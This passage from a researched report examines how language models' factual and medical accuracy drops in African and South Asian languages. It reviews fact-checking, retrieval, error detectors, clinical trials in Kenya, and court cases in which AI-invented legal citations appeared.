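| Africa | 43 / 66 / 67 | 19 / 24 / 58 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Latin America | 60 / 82 / 83 | 25 / 40 / 82 | 97 / 98 / 97 |
| Middle East | 63 / 85 / 76 | 26 / 38 / 76 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 / 87 / 84 | 42 / 46 / 85 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
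| Europe | 76 / 92 / 87 | 33 / 69 / 87 | 99 / 98 / 99 |
| North America | 75 / 97 / 96 | 52 / 74 / 93 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Adding Wikipedia lowered overall accuracy for all three models, from 65% to 33% for GPT-4o, from 85% to 49% for Claude and from 82% to 80% for Llama. Most of the loss came from "unclear" verdicts, which the researchers counted as wrong. GPT-4o's count rose from 184 without Wikipedia to 396 with it, and Claude's rose from 49 to 285.

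Wikipedia did not make the models less accurate on the claims they labelled true or false. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time without Wikipedia and 97% with it, Claude 92% both times, and Llama 83% and 84%. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o labelled 4 false claims as true, down from 21, and Claude labelled 17, down from 36. But a model that answers "unclear" to two thirds of claims isn't much use for fact-checking.

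An encyclopedia often has nothing on a particular news story. For instance, to check a quotation in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised rich Africans, GPT-4o opened the page on Putin, requested two sections that didn't exist, and finally retrieved a passage about an opinion pollster.

Coelho and colleagues conclude that a general source like Wikipedia lacks regional detail and so widens the gap between the Global North and South. Claude's results fit this well. Its accuracy fell by 23 points in both North America and Europe, and by 41 to 47 points in the other four regions. Those four include Asia-Pacific, which the researchers count as part of the Global North even though it contains many poorer countries. The divide is therefore closer to one between the West and everywhere else, roughly as one would expect if Wikipedia covers Western news most fully.

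Results for the other two models don't support the conclusion. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most in Europe, and its North–South gap stayed at 19 points. Llama's gap grew from 14 to 16 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance with 300 statements on each side.

When given the right article, all three models scored 97–100% in every region, and the gap between North and South was at most two percentage points. The task was easy because the claim usually appeared in the headline or near the top of the article. Still, the result shows that these models could read an English article about Africa as reliably as one about North America. The researchers had already found the article for them, and the BBC audit suggests that chatbots fail most often at finding the right article.

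### Finding and reading documents in African languages

Search is even harder when the question or the document is in an African language. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) splits fact-checking into three steps and tests each in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. The health claims are based on World Health Organization articles that human translators translated into each language. The claims about culture and news are based on Wikipedia pages and news reports written in each language.

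The first step is to find the right documents in a large collection. The score for this step runs from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On culture and news, the search model that did best in the African languages averaged 0.53 in those languages and 0.74 in English. Scores fell by 50–70% when a health query had to bring up the same article in all 11 languages instead of only the query's own.

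The second step is to find the sentences in the document that support or contradict a claim. On the health articles, whose content is the same in every language, the best model for African languages scored 0.74 in English and averaged 0.41 in the other languages, with Yorùbá lowest at 0.29. Using a Qwen search model with 13 times as many parameters raised the African average only from 0.34 to 0.37. On culture and news, an old keyword-matching method beat every neural model in the African languages.

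One likely cause of the gap is a shortage of training data. *KinyaColBERT* (2025), which presents a search model for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, reports that African-language text makes up less than 0.2% of the training data for XLM-R, a popular multilingual model.

In the third step, a language model reads the document and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information. In the African languages, most open models did about as well as guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, came close to 60%. Pointing the models to the relevant sentences made little consistent difference. Azime and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on what they had learned in training. But the models had the whole document either way, so the pointers added no new facts.

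Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the score of the model AfriqueQwen-14B from 34% to as much as 77%. Without examples, it scored almost exactly one third on the health claims in nearly every language, which suggests that it was giving almost every claim the same label. The examples probably taught it the task rather than anything about health or Africa. Additional training on about 2,300 claims raised its average on the health claims in African languages from 34% to 60% with the pointers and from 33% to 47% without them. The gain was larger with the pointers, so the model had evidently learned to use them.

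### Translating the question first

A developer could avoid some of these problems by translating everything into English before the model sees it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tried this with Romanian and Greek claims, using machine translation and giving the models the correct evidence:

| Model | Romanian | Romanian translated to English | Greek | Greek translated to English |
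|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.9% | 50.5% | 24.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen | 34.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Translation helped in every case, and it helped Llama far more than Qwen, but it did not close the gap. Llama scored 80% on the English originals, and the study attributes part of the remaining 30-point gap to context lost in translation. Machine translation handles Romanian and Greek fairly well, so the loss would probably be larger in Igbo or Wolof.

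Translation also has limited benefit for questions about poorly documented places, because even a perfect translation would only raise a model's score to its English level. On the Nigerian questions from Afolabi and colleagues, that would take Qwen3 from 5% in Yorùbá to 18%, and GPT-5.6 from 22% to 28%.

### Teaching a fact in English and asking for it in Tamil

Developers can also try to make a model carry facts from one language to another. In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught two small models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about Singaporean culture using only English material. They then tested the models on 500 questions translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

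The first part aligns the languages. The researchers fed each model pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in English and another language, and trained it to represent the two similarly. For each sentence, the training procedure tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + e^(s₃/τ) + …) )

Here s₁ is the similarity between the sentence and its translation, s₂, s₃ and so on are its similarities to unrelated sentences, and τ is a constant. If τ is 0.1 and there are two unrelated sentences whose similarities are 0.2 and 0.1, raising the translation's similarity from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.41 to about 0.001. Zheng and colleagues trained models with this loss on 100,000 sentence pairs per language and then on 10,000 pairs of paragraphs. They continued ordinary next-word training at the same time so that the models wouldn't lose what they had already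 learned.

In the second part, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 worked examples to reason in English, write a short English answer, and only then reply in the language of the question.

Linguists marked the answers. A reply passed only if it was complete and contained no errors, so a reply that explained Singapore's "kampong spirit", the neighbourliness of its old villages, but left out the origins that the question also asked about would fail. The table shows the share that passed, for Gemma / Llama:

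| Method | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| English training only | 9% / 4% | 16% / 18% | 1% / 2% |
| English training plus retrieval | 53% / 58% | 50% / 52% | 30% / 31% |
| Reasoning through English | 48% / 50% | 55% / 41% | 38% / 43% |
| Full method | 71% / 74% | 66% / 63% | 60% / 55% |

The gain in Tamil, from 1% to 60%, is large. Over 90% of the original Tamil errors were replies unrelated to the question. Llama with the full method scored 94% in English, so Tamil speakers still got far fewer good answers. The retrieval result is also a weak benchmark because it used one basic search model and only two paragraphs per question.

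Zheng and colleagues also compared their 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion version, which scored only 24% in Tamil. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the larger model had not received the lessons on Singapore.

This method remedies the language effect when the facts are available in English, as they are for Singapore, where English is an official language. It also needs a lot of translated text. Even for Malay and Tamil, the researchers found no good public collection of sentence pairs and had to use their own.

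### Adding local facts to the training text

The two models adapted to Nigerian languages showed that training in a language does not necessarily teach facts about the place where people speak it. Afolabi and colleagues propose adding official tables to the training text and measuring whether accuracy on Nigerian statistics rises, but leave that experiment for later.

They are also inconsistent about which fix would work. Their analysis predicts that retrieving official tables would fix the problem better than more training would, but their conclusion argues that African users need those statistics in the training text. Both could help, but anyone who builds a chatbot can connect it to a database of official figures, while only a model's developer can change what it trains on.

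### Flagging answers that are probably wrong

Software might be able to detect a model's wrong answers even when the model can't give the right ones. Datta and colleagues tested three such detectors on four open models. One is a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers as it begins to answer. The other two run the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the model may be wrong.

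The researchers scored detectors on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than a coin toss. The score is the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen wrong answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. These are the averages across the four models for one version of the internal classifier, which generally beat the repeated-question methods:

| Language | Capitals: correct answers | Capitals: detection | Humanities exam: correct answers | Humanities exam: detection |
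|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 79 | 66% | 79 |
| Hindi | 32% | 71 | 46% | 66 |
| Bengali | 28% | 74 | 42% | 62 |
| Urdu | 26% | 70 | not tested | not tested |

On questions about capitals, the models lost more than half of their accuracy in the South Asian languages, while detection performance fell by 5 to 9 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that performance falls much less for detectors than for the models, and suggest this is because a yes-or-no judgement is easier than producing the answer.

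Detection held up well on short factual questions, but on the exam it fell as much as the models' accuracy did. In Bengali, the models' lead over guessing on this four-option exam shrank from 41 points to 17, and the detector's lead over a coin toss shrank from 29 points to 12, a loss of about 59% in both cases.

The detectors also need training data in each language. A classifier trained only on English answers scored between 52 and 56, barely better than chance, on answers about capitals in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. Training on all five languages together brought the scores back to between 67 and 71. A working detector for Hausa would therefore probably need a set of graded Hausa answers.

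A newer detector does better overall but weakens more in languages with less text. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) read the internal numbers from many layers of a model instead of one. They translated two English test sets into French, Bangla (Bengali) and Amharic. With Mistral-7B on one of the sets, their detector scored 98.4 in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bangla and 78.5 in Amharic, where the best earlier method scored 62.3.

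The near-perfect English scores probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the models in this test read ready-made right and wrong answers instead of writing their own. In the other test set, the right answers came from a reference list and the wrong ones from a small language model, so a detector could partly learn to tell the two sources apart. The Amharic score on that set was 75.8.

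Both internal detectors need access to a model's inner workings, which users of ChatGPT or Claude do not have. Methods that ask the same question repeatedly work with any chatbot, but they cost more to run and were less accurate.

### What each remedy needs

Web search needs a document that exists, is indexed and ranks high. The other remedies avoid some of these conditions but add their own:

| Remedy | Must a document exist? | Must a search engine index it and rank it high? | What else it needs |
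|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | Yes | A model that reads the document's language well |
| Supplying the document | Yes | No | Someone who already has it |
| Translating the question first | Yes, usually in English | Only if the chatbot then searches | A good translator for the language |
| Training that links languages | Yes, in the training text | No | A large set of translated sentences |
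| Adding local documents to training | Yes | No | A developer willing to retrain the model |
| Flagging likely errors | No | No | Graded answers in the language, and often access to the model's internals |

The search experiments differed in whether the right document existed, whether the model could search the source that held it, and whether it ranked high enough to be found. The World Bank questions met all three conditions. In the Wikipedia test, the answer was in a newspaper report or a fact-check, but the model could search only Wikipedia. BBC Hindi's stories were online, but English pages often ranked above them. Flagging errors is the only remedy in the table that could have helped voters in Sri Lanka, because the election commission's website had no current list of candidates.

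The Nigerian survey report meets the first condition. Afolabi and colleagues could put their 100 questions to the same models with search turned on, to check whether a search engine would rank the report first and whether a model would find the right row in a long PDF.

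## Health questions: expert-graded tests and clinic trials

In health, researchers have measured both how often models err in different languages and how patients fare when clinicians use the models. The language tests mostly use translated exam questions. The most direct evidence about patients comes from Kenya, where a chain of clinics randomly assigned its staff to work with or without a model that checked their decisions.

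### The same medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) puts the same 1,000 medical questions in English and eight other languages. The researchers started from machine translations and had two medical experts check and correct each one. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one clinical statement follows from another. Ten models also wrote free answers, which an LLM judge scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and safety. These are the averages across models:

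| Language | Accuracy lost compared with English (points) | Free answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 59.7% |

Weaker models account for most of the accuracy lost in Swahili and Zulu. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79–84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, at most 5.5 points below their average in the other six languages. No other model scored above 60% in those three. GPT-5.4's free answers scored about the same in the three languages (4.35) as in the other six (4.31). The same gap between strong and weak models appeared on the Nigerian statistics.

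A model's overall score can hide gaps between languages as well as between regions. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% across all nine languages, but Qwen lost 27 points in the three lower-resource languages and Gemma lost 10.

Many of the poor free answers in Swahili and Zulu were hard to understand. The judge found problems with medical terms in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. The wrong language or a mix of languages appeared in 17% of the Swahili answers and 31% of the Zulu ones. The judge gave a low safety score to 17% of the Swahili answers and 23% of the Zulu ones.

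Those safety figures are uncertain because doctors checked the judge only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, on 45 answers in each language. The judge's average score almost exactly matched the doctors' in Thai but was 0.76 points lower on the five-point scale in Japanese. The judge found the most faults in Swahili and Zulu, where nobody checked it, so it may find too many faults there or miss errors that a doctor who speaks the language would notice. Multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on the judge, are also far lower in Swahili and Zulu.

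*HealMed* also compared scores on the corrected questions with scores on the raw machine translations. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, they differed by an average of 4 to 6 points, with the corrections sometimes raising scores and sometimes lowering them. A gap of a few points between languages therefore means little if nobody has checked the translations, but the 29-point loss in Zulu is too large for translation errors to explain.

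### Retraining small models on translated exams

Most of these translations came from GlobMed, a larger collection that Yang, Li and colleagues built from 11 existing sets of medical questions (*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2026). It has more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages, seven of which count as low-resource: Bengali, Malay, Swahili, Urdu, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu.

The researchers tested 56 models in only 12 of the 20 languages. None of the 12 is South Asian, so the results don't measure medical accuracy in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.3%. Nearly all the models did much worse in the four African languages than in the questions' original language.

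Extra medical training did not reliably improve models. MedGemma-27B beat the general model it came from by 6 points overall, but several other medical models did worse than their general versions. *HealMed* also found that its three medical models scored 14 to 21 points lower in the lower-resource languages.

Yang and colleagues then retrained four small models on GlobMed questions in the 12 test languages. MedGemma-4B's score rose from 42.0% to 57.3% and Qwen3-4B's from 43.8% to 62.2%. The gains were largest in the African languages. They report that one score in a low-resource language more than tripled, but the smallest models score so low in those languages before retraining that they can still be unreliable after a threefold gain.

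Some of the improvement may come from learning the test's format, because the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions. The study tested the retrained models only on questions with fixed answers, so it is unknown whether the models also give better advice in their own words. Even after retraining, Qwen3-4B was 15 points behind Gemini. Its main advantage is that it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, which matters in a clinic with poor internet access.

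### A test in which models seem to do worse in English

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, including Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili. GPT-4o wrote the questions, mostly from MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. Three of the tests measure hallucination. One adds a confident but wrong suggestion to a multiple-choice question, another asks nonsensical health questions that the model should reject, and the third uses questions whose right answer is "none of the above".

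Models generally did best in English on all three tests. On the nonsensical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1% in English and 85.9% in Hindi. On the "none of the above" questions, the small Llama 3.2 scored 73.8% in English and 61.5% in Hausa.

A separate test of "honesty" seems to show the opposite:

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70% | 97% | 98% |
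| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 98% | 99% |

These figures give the share of replies in which the model said it was unsure, so a higher figure in English does not mean more hallucination. Ghosh and colleagues meant to count cases in which a model abstains instead of answering wrongly, but their LLM judge was given only the reply, not the correct answer. A model that answered every question correctly and confidently would score zero.

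Models know more medicine in English, but that explains at most part of why they say "unsure" less often there. The models in *HealMed* lost only 2 to 4 points in Spanish, far less than the 25 to 28 points here. Models also abstained less in languages such as Hausa and Somali than in better-resourced languages, the opposite of what we would expect if they abstained mainly because they lacked knowledge.

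The honesty scores are poor evidence about any language because the data may be faulty. The judge's instructions include a rule about finding the first gender mentioned in the reply, evidently left over from a different test. Three medical models also scored exactly one point apart, in the same order, in English, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which independent measurements would almost never produce.

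### Hindi messages in Latin letters

Exam questions are also neater than what patients write. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers sent to an Indian maternal health charity in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The senders typed 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages in Latin letters instead of the language's own script.

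Eight models sorted each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. Their scores, out of 100, account for both missed cases and false alarms in each category. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on messages in the languages' own scripts and 75.9 on those in Latin letters, and the open model Qwen3-80B scored 78.2 and 70.5. In Nepali, one model scored 24 points lower on messages in Latin letters than on those in the language's own script.

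The type of mistake matters more than the overall score. These are the averages for the four best models:

| Correct label | Models' label | English | Own script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
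| Not an emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Writing in Latin letters barely changed the share of emergencies that the models recognised. It mostly caused them to label routine questions as vague or urgent. For example, GPT-4o called the Hindi message "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" (what to do and not do in the eighth month) too vague, but correctly classed a similar question in Marathi script as routine. Mistakes like this waste staff time, but missed emergencies are more dangerous, and the models missed about a third of them in every script and in English.

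Khullar and colleagues warn that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by the 56% they assume write in Latin letters, and then by an average loss of 8.6%. But not everyone the programmes reached has sent a message, and the charity was still piloting the models, so the figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

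People who use Latin letters may also write about different things, so the researchers ran a second test in which GPT-4o translated the same 453 health prompts into each of the six languages in both scripts. Models scored 5.4 points lower on the Latin versions, so the script itself causes part of the loss.

The reason for errors on Latin-letter text varies by language. In the real messages, one model failed to understand the message in 81% of its errors on Latin-letter Kannada and 74% of those on Telugu. In Hindi, the model's written reasoning showed that it had understood the message in 73% of its errors. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the Latin alphabet helped models in Swahili and Turkish, but those languages have standard Latin spellings, while people spell Hindi in Latin letters in many different ways.

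Converting messages written in Latin letters back into their native script before classifying them raised Qwen3's score from 70.5 to 78.0. But when GPT-4o converted every message and reasoned step by step, the share of emergencies it caught in Latin-letter messages fell from 64% to 52%. The best approach was to convert only the messages that a model had first classified as too vague, which raised that share to 69%.

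### Questions from African medical schools

A licensing exam translated into Swahili can measure how language affects a model's accuracy, but not whether the model knows medicine as clinicians in Tanzania practise it. The questions in HealMed and GlobMed come from existing collections, several of which are based on American or Spanish exams. A correct answer may depend on a scan that a rural clinic can't offer or a drug it doesn't stock.

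AfriMed-QA, which Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the language fixed and tests knowledge, using roughly 15,000 English questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 models tested did worse on its multiple-choice questions than on American medical licensing questions, and many small models struggled to reach a passing score. This could be because the models lack relevant knowledge, but the two sets of questions were not matched for difficulty. Members of the public tended to prefer the models' answers to clinicians', but their preferences are a weak guide to whether medical advice is correct.

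### A tool that checks clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

These tests don't measure what happens when a clinician uses a model with real patients. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work, though the officers still make every decision. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background while an officer fills in a patient's electronic record. It shows a green tick, a yellow warning that the officer may open, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

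The design addresses some of the weaknesses seen in language tests. The model works from a trained officer's notes, not a patient's own messages. Its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and details about Penda's clinics, so it doesn't have to rely on its training for Kenyan practice. Penda adjusted the tool so that it wouldn't recommend diagnostic tests the clinics couldn't do.

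*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of the AI decision support tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned 57 officers to have the tool and 49 to work without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but this appears to be an error, since the two groups' visits add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

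Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, these numbers imply that officers without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in over half, even though the company had already invested heavily in quality.

Penda had to encourage officers to use the advice. In the first month, officers with the tool left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it, although Penda considered the alerts good. Penda then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts, as the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

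The study has two main weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for it, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who did the rating. Those doctors saw only the notes, and the tool prompts for missing details, so higher ratings could partly reflect better note-keeping. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

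### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the same tool improved patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

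| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

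An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool. On the main outcome, the raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and officers, and the two groups' patients came from very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the others. If failures were more common in clinics like that, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

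The adjusted result is still not statistically significant. The researchers estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so even a useful tool could prevent few failures in a trial of this size.

Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool, including their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which helped to run the trial, says the tool was used safely and improved clinical decision-making, without significantly changing patients' short-term outcomes. Describing the improvement as better recorded decisions would be closer to the evidence, because the reviewers rated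 the officers' notes.

The trial may have underestimated how much the tool could help elsewhere. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in clinics where half the officers had just used the tool for weeks, so some in the comparison group may have learned from it. An earlier rule-based system had also raised adherence to guidelines at Penda from the national level of 40% to over 90%. A worse-run clinic would have more errors to catch, but it might lack the electronic records and coaching the tool depends on.

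Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate or mostly so, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and an independent review linked none of these events to the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

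### How a fallible tool can help

Michigan Public (2026) describes how a Nairobi clinical officer called Njeri found a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. Njeri credits the AI Consult tool and says the child would otherwise have gone home. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but it shows how a model that makes mistakes can still improve care if it corrects more errors than it causes.

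Suppose that officers working alone make 34 diagnostic errors in 100 visits, about the rate that the first Kenyan study implies. The tool spots 14 of them, and officers act on half of those warnings, which removes 7 errors. Bad advice from the tool causes 2 new errors. The total falls from 34 to 29, about the improvement that Korom and colleagues measured, even though the tool misses 20 of the original 34 errors.

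Now suppose a hospital's specialists make only 5 errors in 100 visits. If the tool again spots about two-fifths of them and the specialists act on half its warnings, it removes one error. If it still causes two new ones, the total rises to 6. Whether the tool helps or harms therefore depends on the care patients would otherwise get. Many patients in sub-Saharan Africa have no specialist to consult, because the region has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries.

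This argument doesn't carry over directly to patients who ask a chatbot themselves. At Penda, an officer examined the patient and could reject bad advice. A pregnant woman who sends a WhatsApp message in Hindi has no such protection if a model alone decides how urgent her message is. A model that recognises two-thirds of emergencies might help or harm her, depending on how quickly someone reads the messages now, which Khullar and colleagues did not measure. Replacing a nurse who reads every message within the hour with the model could lead to deaths, but if messages wait for days, the model could save lives by moving urgent ones to the front of the queue.

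## Case reports and surveys: errors that reached courts, governments and the public

The Kenyan trials could count errors because reviewers checked a sample of patient notes. Outside such studies, a chatbot's mistake usually enters the public record only if someone notices it and writes about it. Courts are good at catching and recording these mistakes because opposing lawyers look up the authorities cited in a filing and judges publish their reasons. The best-documented cases from Africa and South Asia therefore involve invented legal citations.

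### Invented case law in South Africa

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, giving the parties' names and a reference to a law report. These citations follow such a regular pattern that a language model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that never existed.

In *Mavundla v MEC*, a dispute over community leadership, lawyers cited seven nonexistent cases when asking the Pietermaritzburg High Court for permission to appeal, according to Bizcommunity. GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers* describes how the judge found out. She asked the lawyer in court which journals the cases came from, and the lawyer couldn't answer but denied using a tool such as ChatGPT. The judge then sent the firm to the court library. Its owner came back without the cases because he was unwilling to pay for copies. The judge gave him another chance and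 said she would also accept copies from SAFLII, a free online database.

The court refused permission to appeal and made the law firm pay for the extra hearings. DW reports that the court also sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. The use of AI is an inference. *Fictional citations, real consequences* (2025), an analysis of the judgment by the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, calls the citations "likely generated by AI".

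In a later case, Judge Smit was drafting a judgment about a refining licence when he found that two cases cited by the company Northbound did not exist. Northbound's lawyer admitted using Legal Genius, an online tool advertised as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation", and blamed the tool and time pressure, the Cape Argus reports. If the tool was trained that way, training on local documents did not stop it from inventing local cases.

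Invented legal citations have also appeared in court rulings. In 2026, three judges in Johannesburg heard an appeal over where a separated couple's children should go to school. The father's lawyers found at least 11 false or inaccurate citations in the acting judge's original judgment, and a senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed them. Some gave a wrong reference or an incorrect quotation for a real case, and one cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*.

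Judge Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of that case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it (Broughton, 2026, *South Africa*). The appeal judges agreed with the acting judge's conclusion and dismissed the appeal. Opperman referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, partly because the commission that disciplines permanent judges has no clear authority over acting ones.

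In July 2026, a Labour Court judge halted disciplinary proceedings against three employees of Matjhabeng Local Municipality who faced misconduct charges. The judge found initial evidence that the official running the hearing had relied on invented authorities, according to *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026).

### An Indian ruling that went unnoticed for nearly two years

The clearest record comes from the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), because the judges checked each citation themselves. In August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. The tribunal's order cited six judgments:

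| Judgment cited by the tribunal | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The reference belongs to a different case, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct reference, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist |
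| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct reference, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist |

A quick check would miss half of the errors, because the references lead to real judgments. These errors resemble source divergence, except that the passage appears in no source.

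The appeal tribunal repeated all six citations in September 2025 and upheld the order. A lawyer for one of the company's directors raised the problem before the Supreme Court, which set aside both rulings on 2 July 2026. The bank swore that its own lawyers had not cited the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

The Supreme Court held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not directly affect the result. It did not say whether the bank should win, and told the tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. This strict rule can harm people who did nothing wrong. The bank lost an order it had held for almost two years because of citations it says it never supplied.

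Indian judges had earlier been more lenient. A trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four judgments that are in no official law report, the Free Press Journal reports. One of the litigants had cited them, according to Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). The state's High Court realised that AI had generated them but still upheld the result on the merits, adding a warning. The Johannesburg judges took much the same approach. India's Supreme Court took up the Andhra Pradesh case in February 2026 and said that basing a decision on such citations was misconduct, not merely an error, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*.

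In its July ruling, the court told the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, to set up a committee and propose disciplinary rules. Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* describes a later case in which the court criticised an advocate for trying to blame the clients for a set of fake judgments.

### South Africa's draft policy on AI

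South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later the news outlet News24 reported that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious. An internal inquiry confirmed that some sources did not exist, and communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after fake academic sources were found in it. The minister, Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from the government news agency, SAnews. He said at least six of the 67 research papers cited were fake, Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026) reports, so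 about one reference in eleven was probably invented. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

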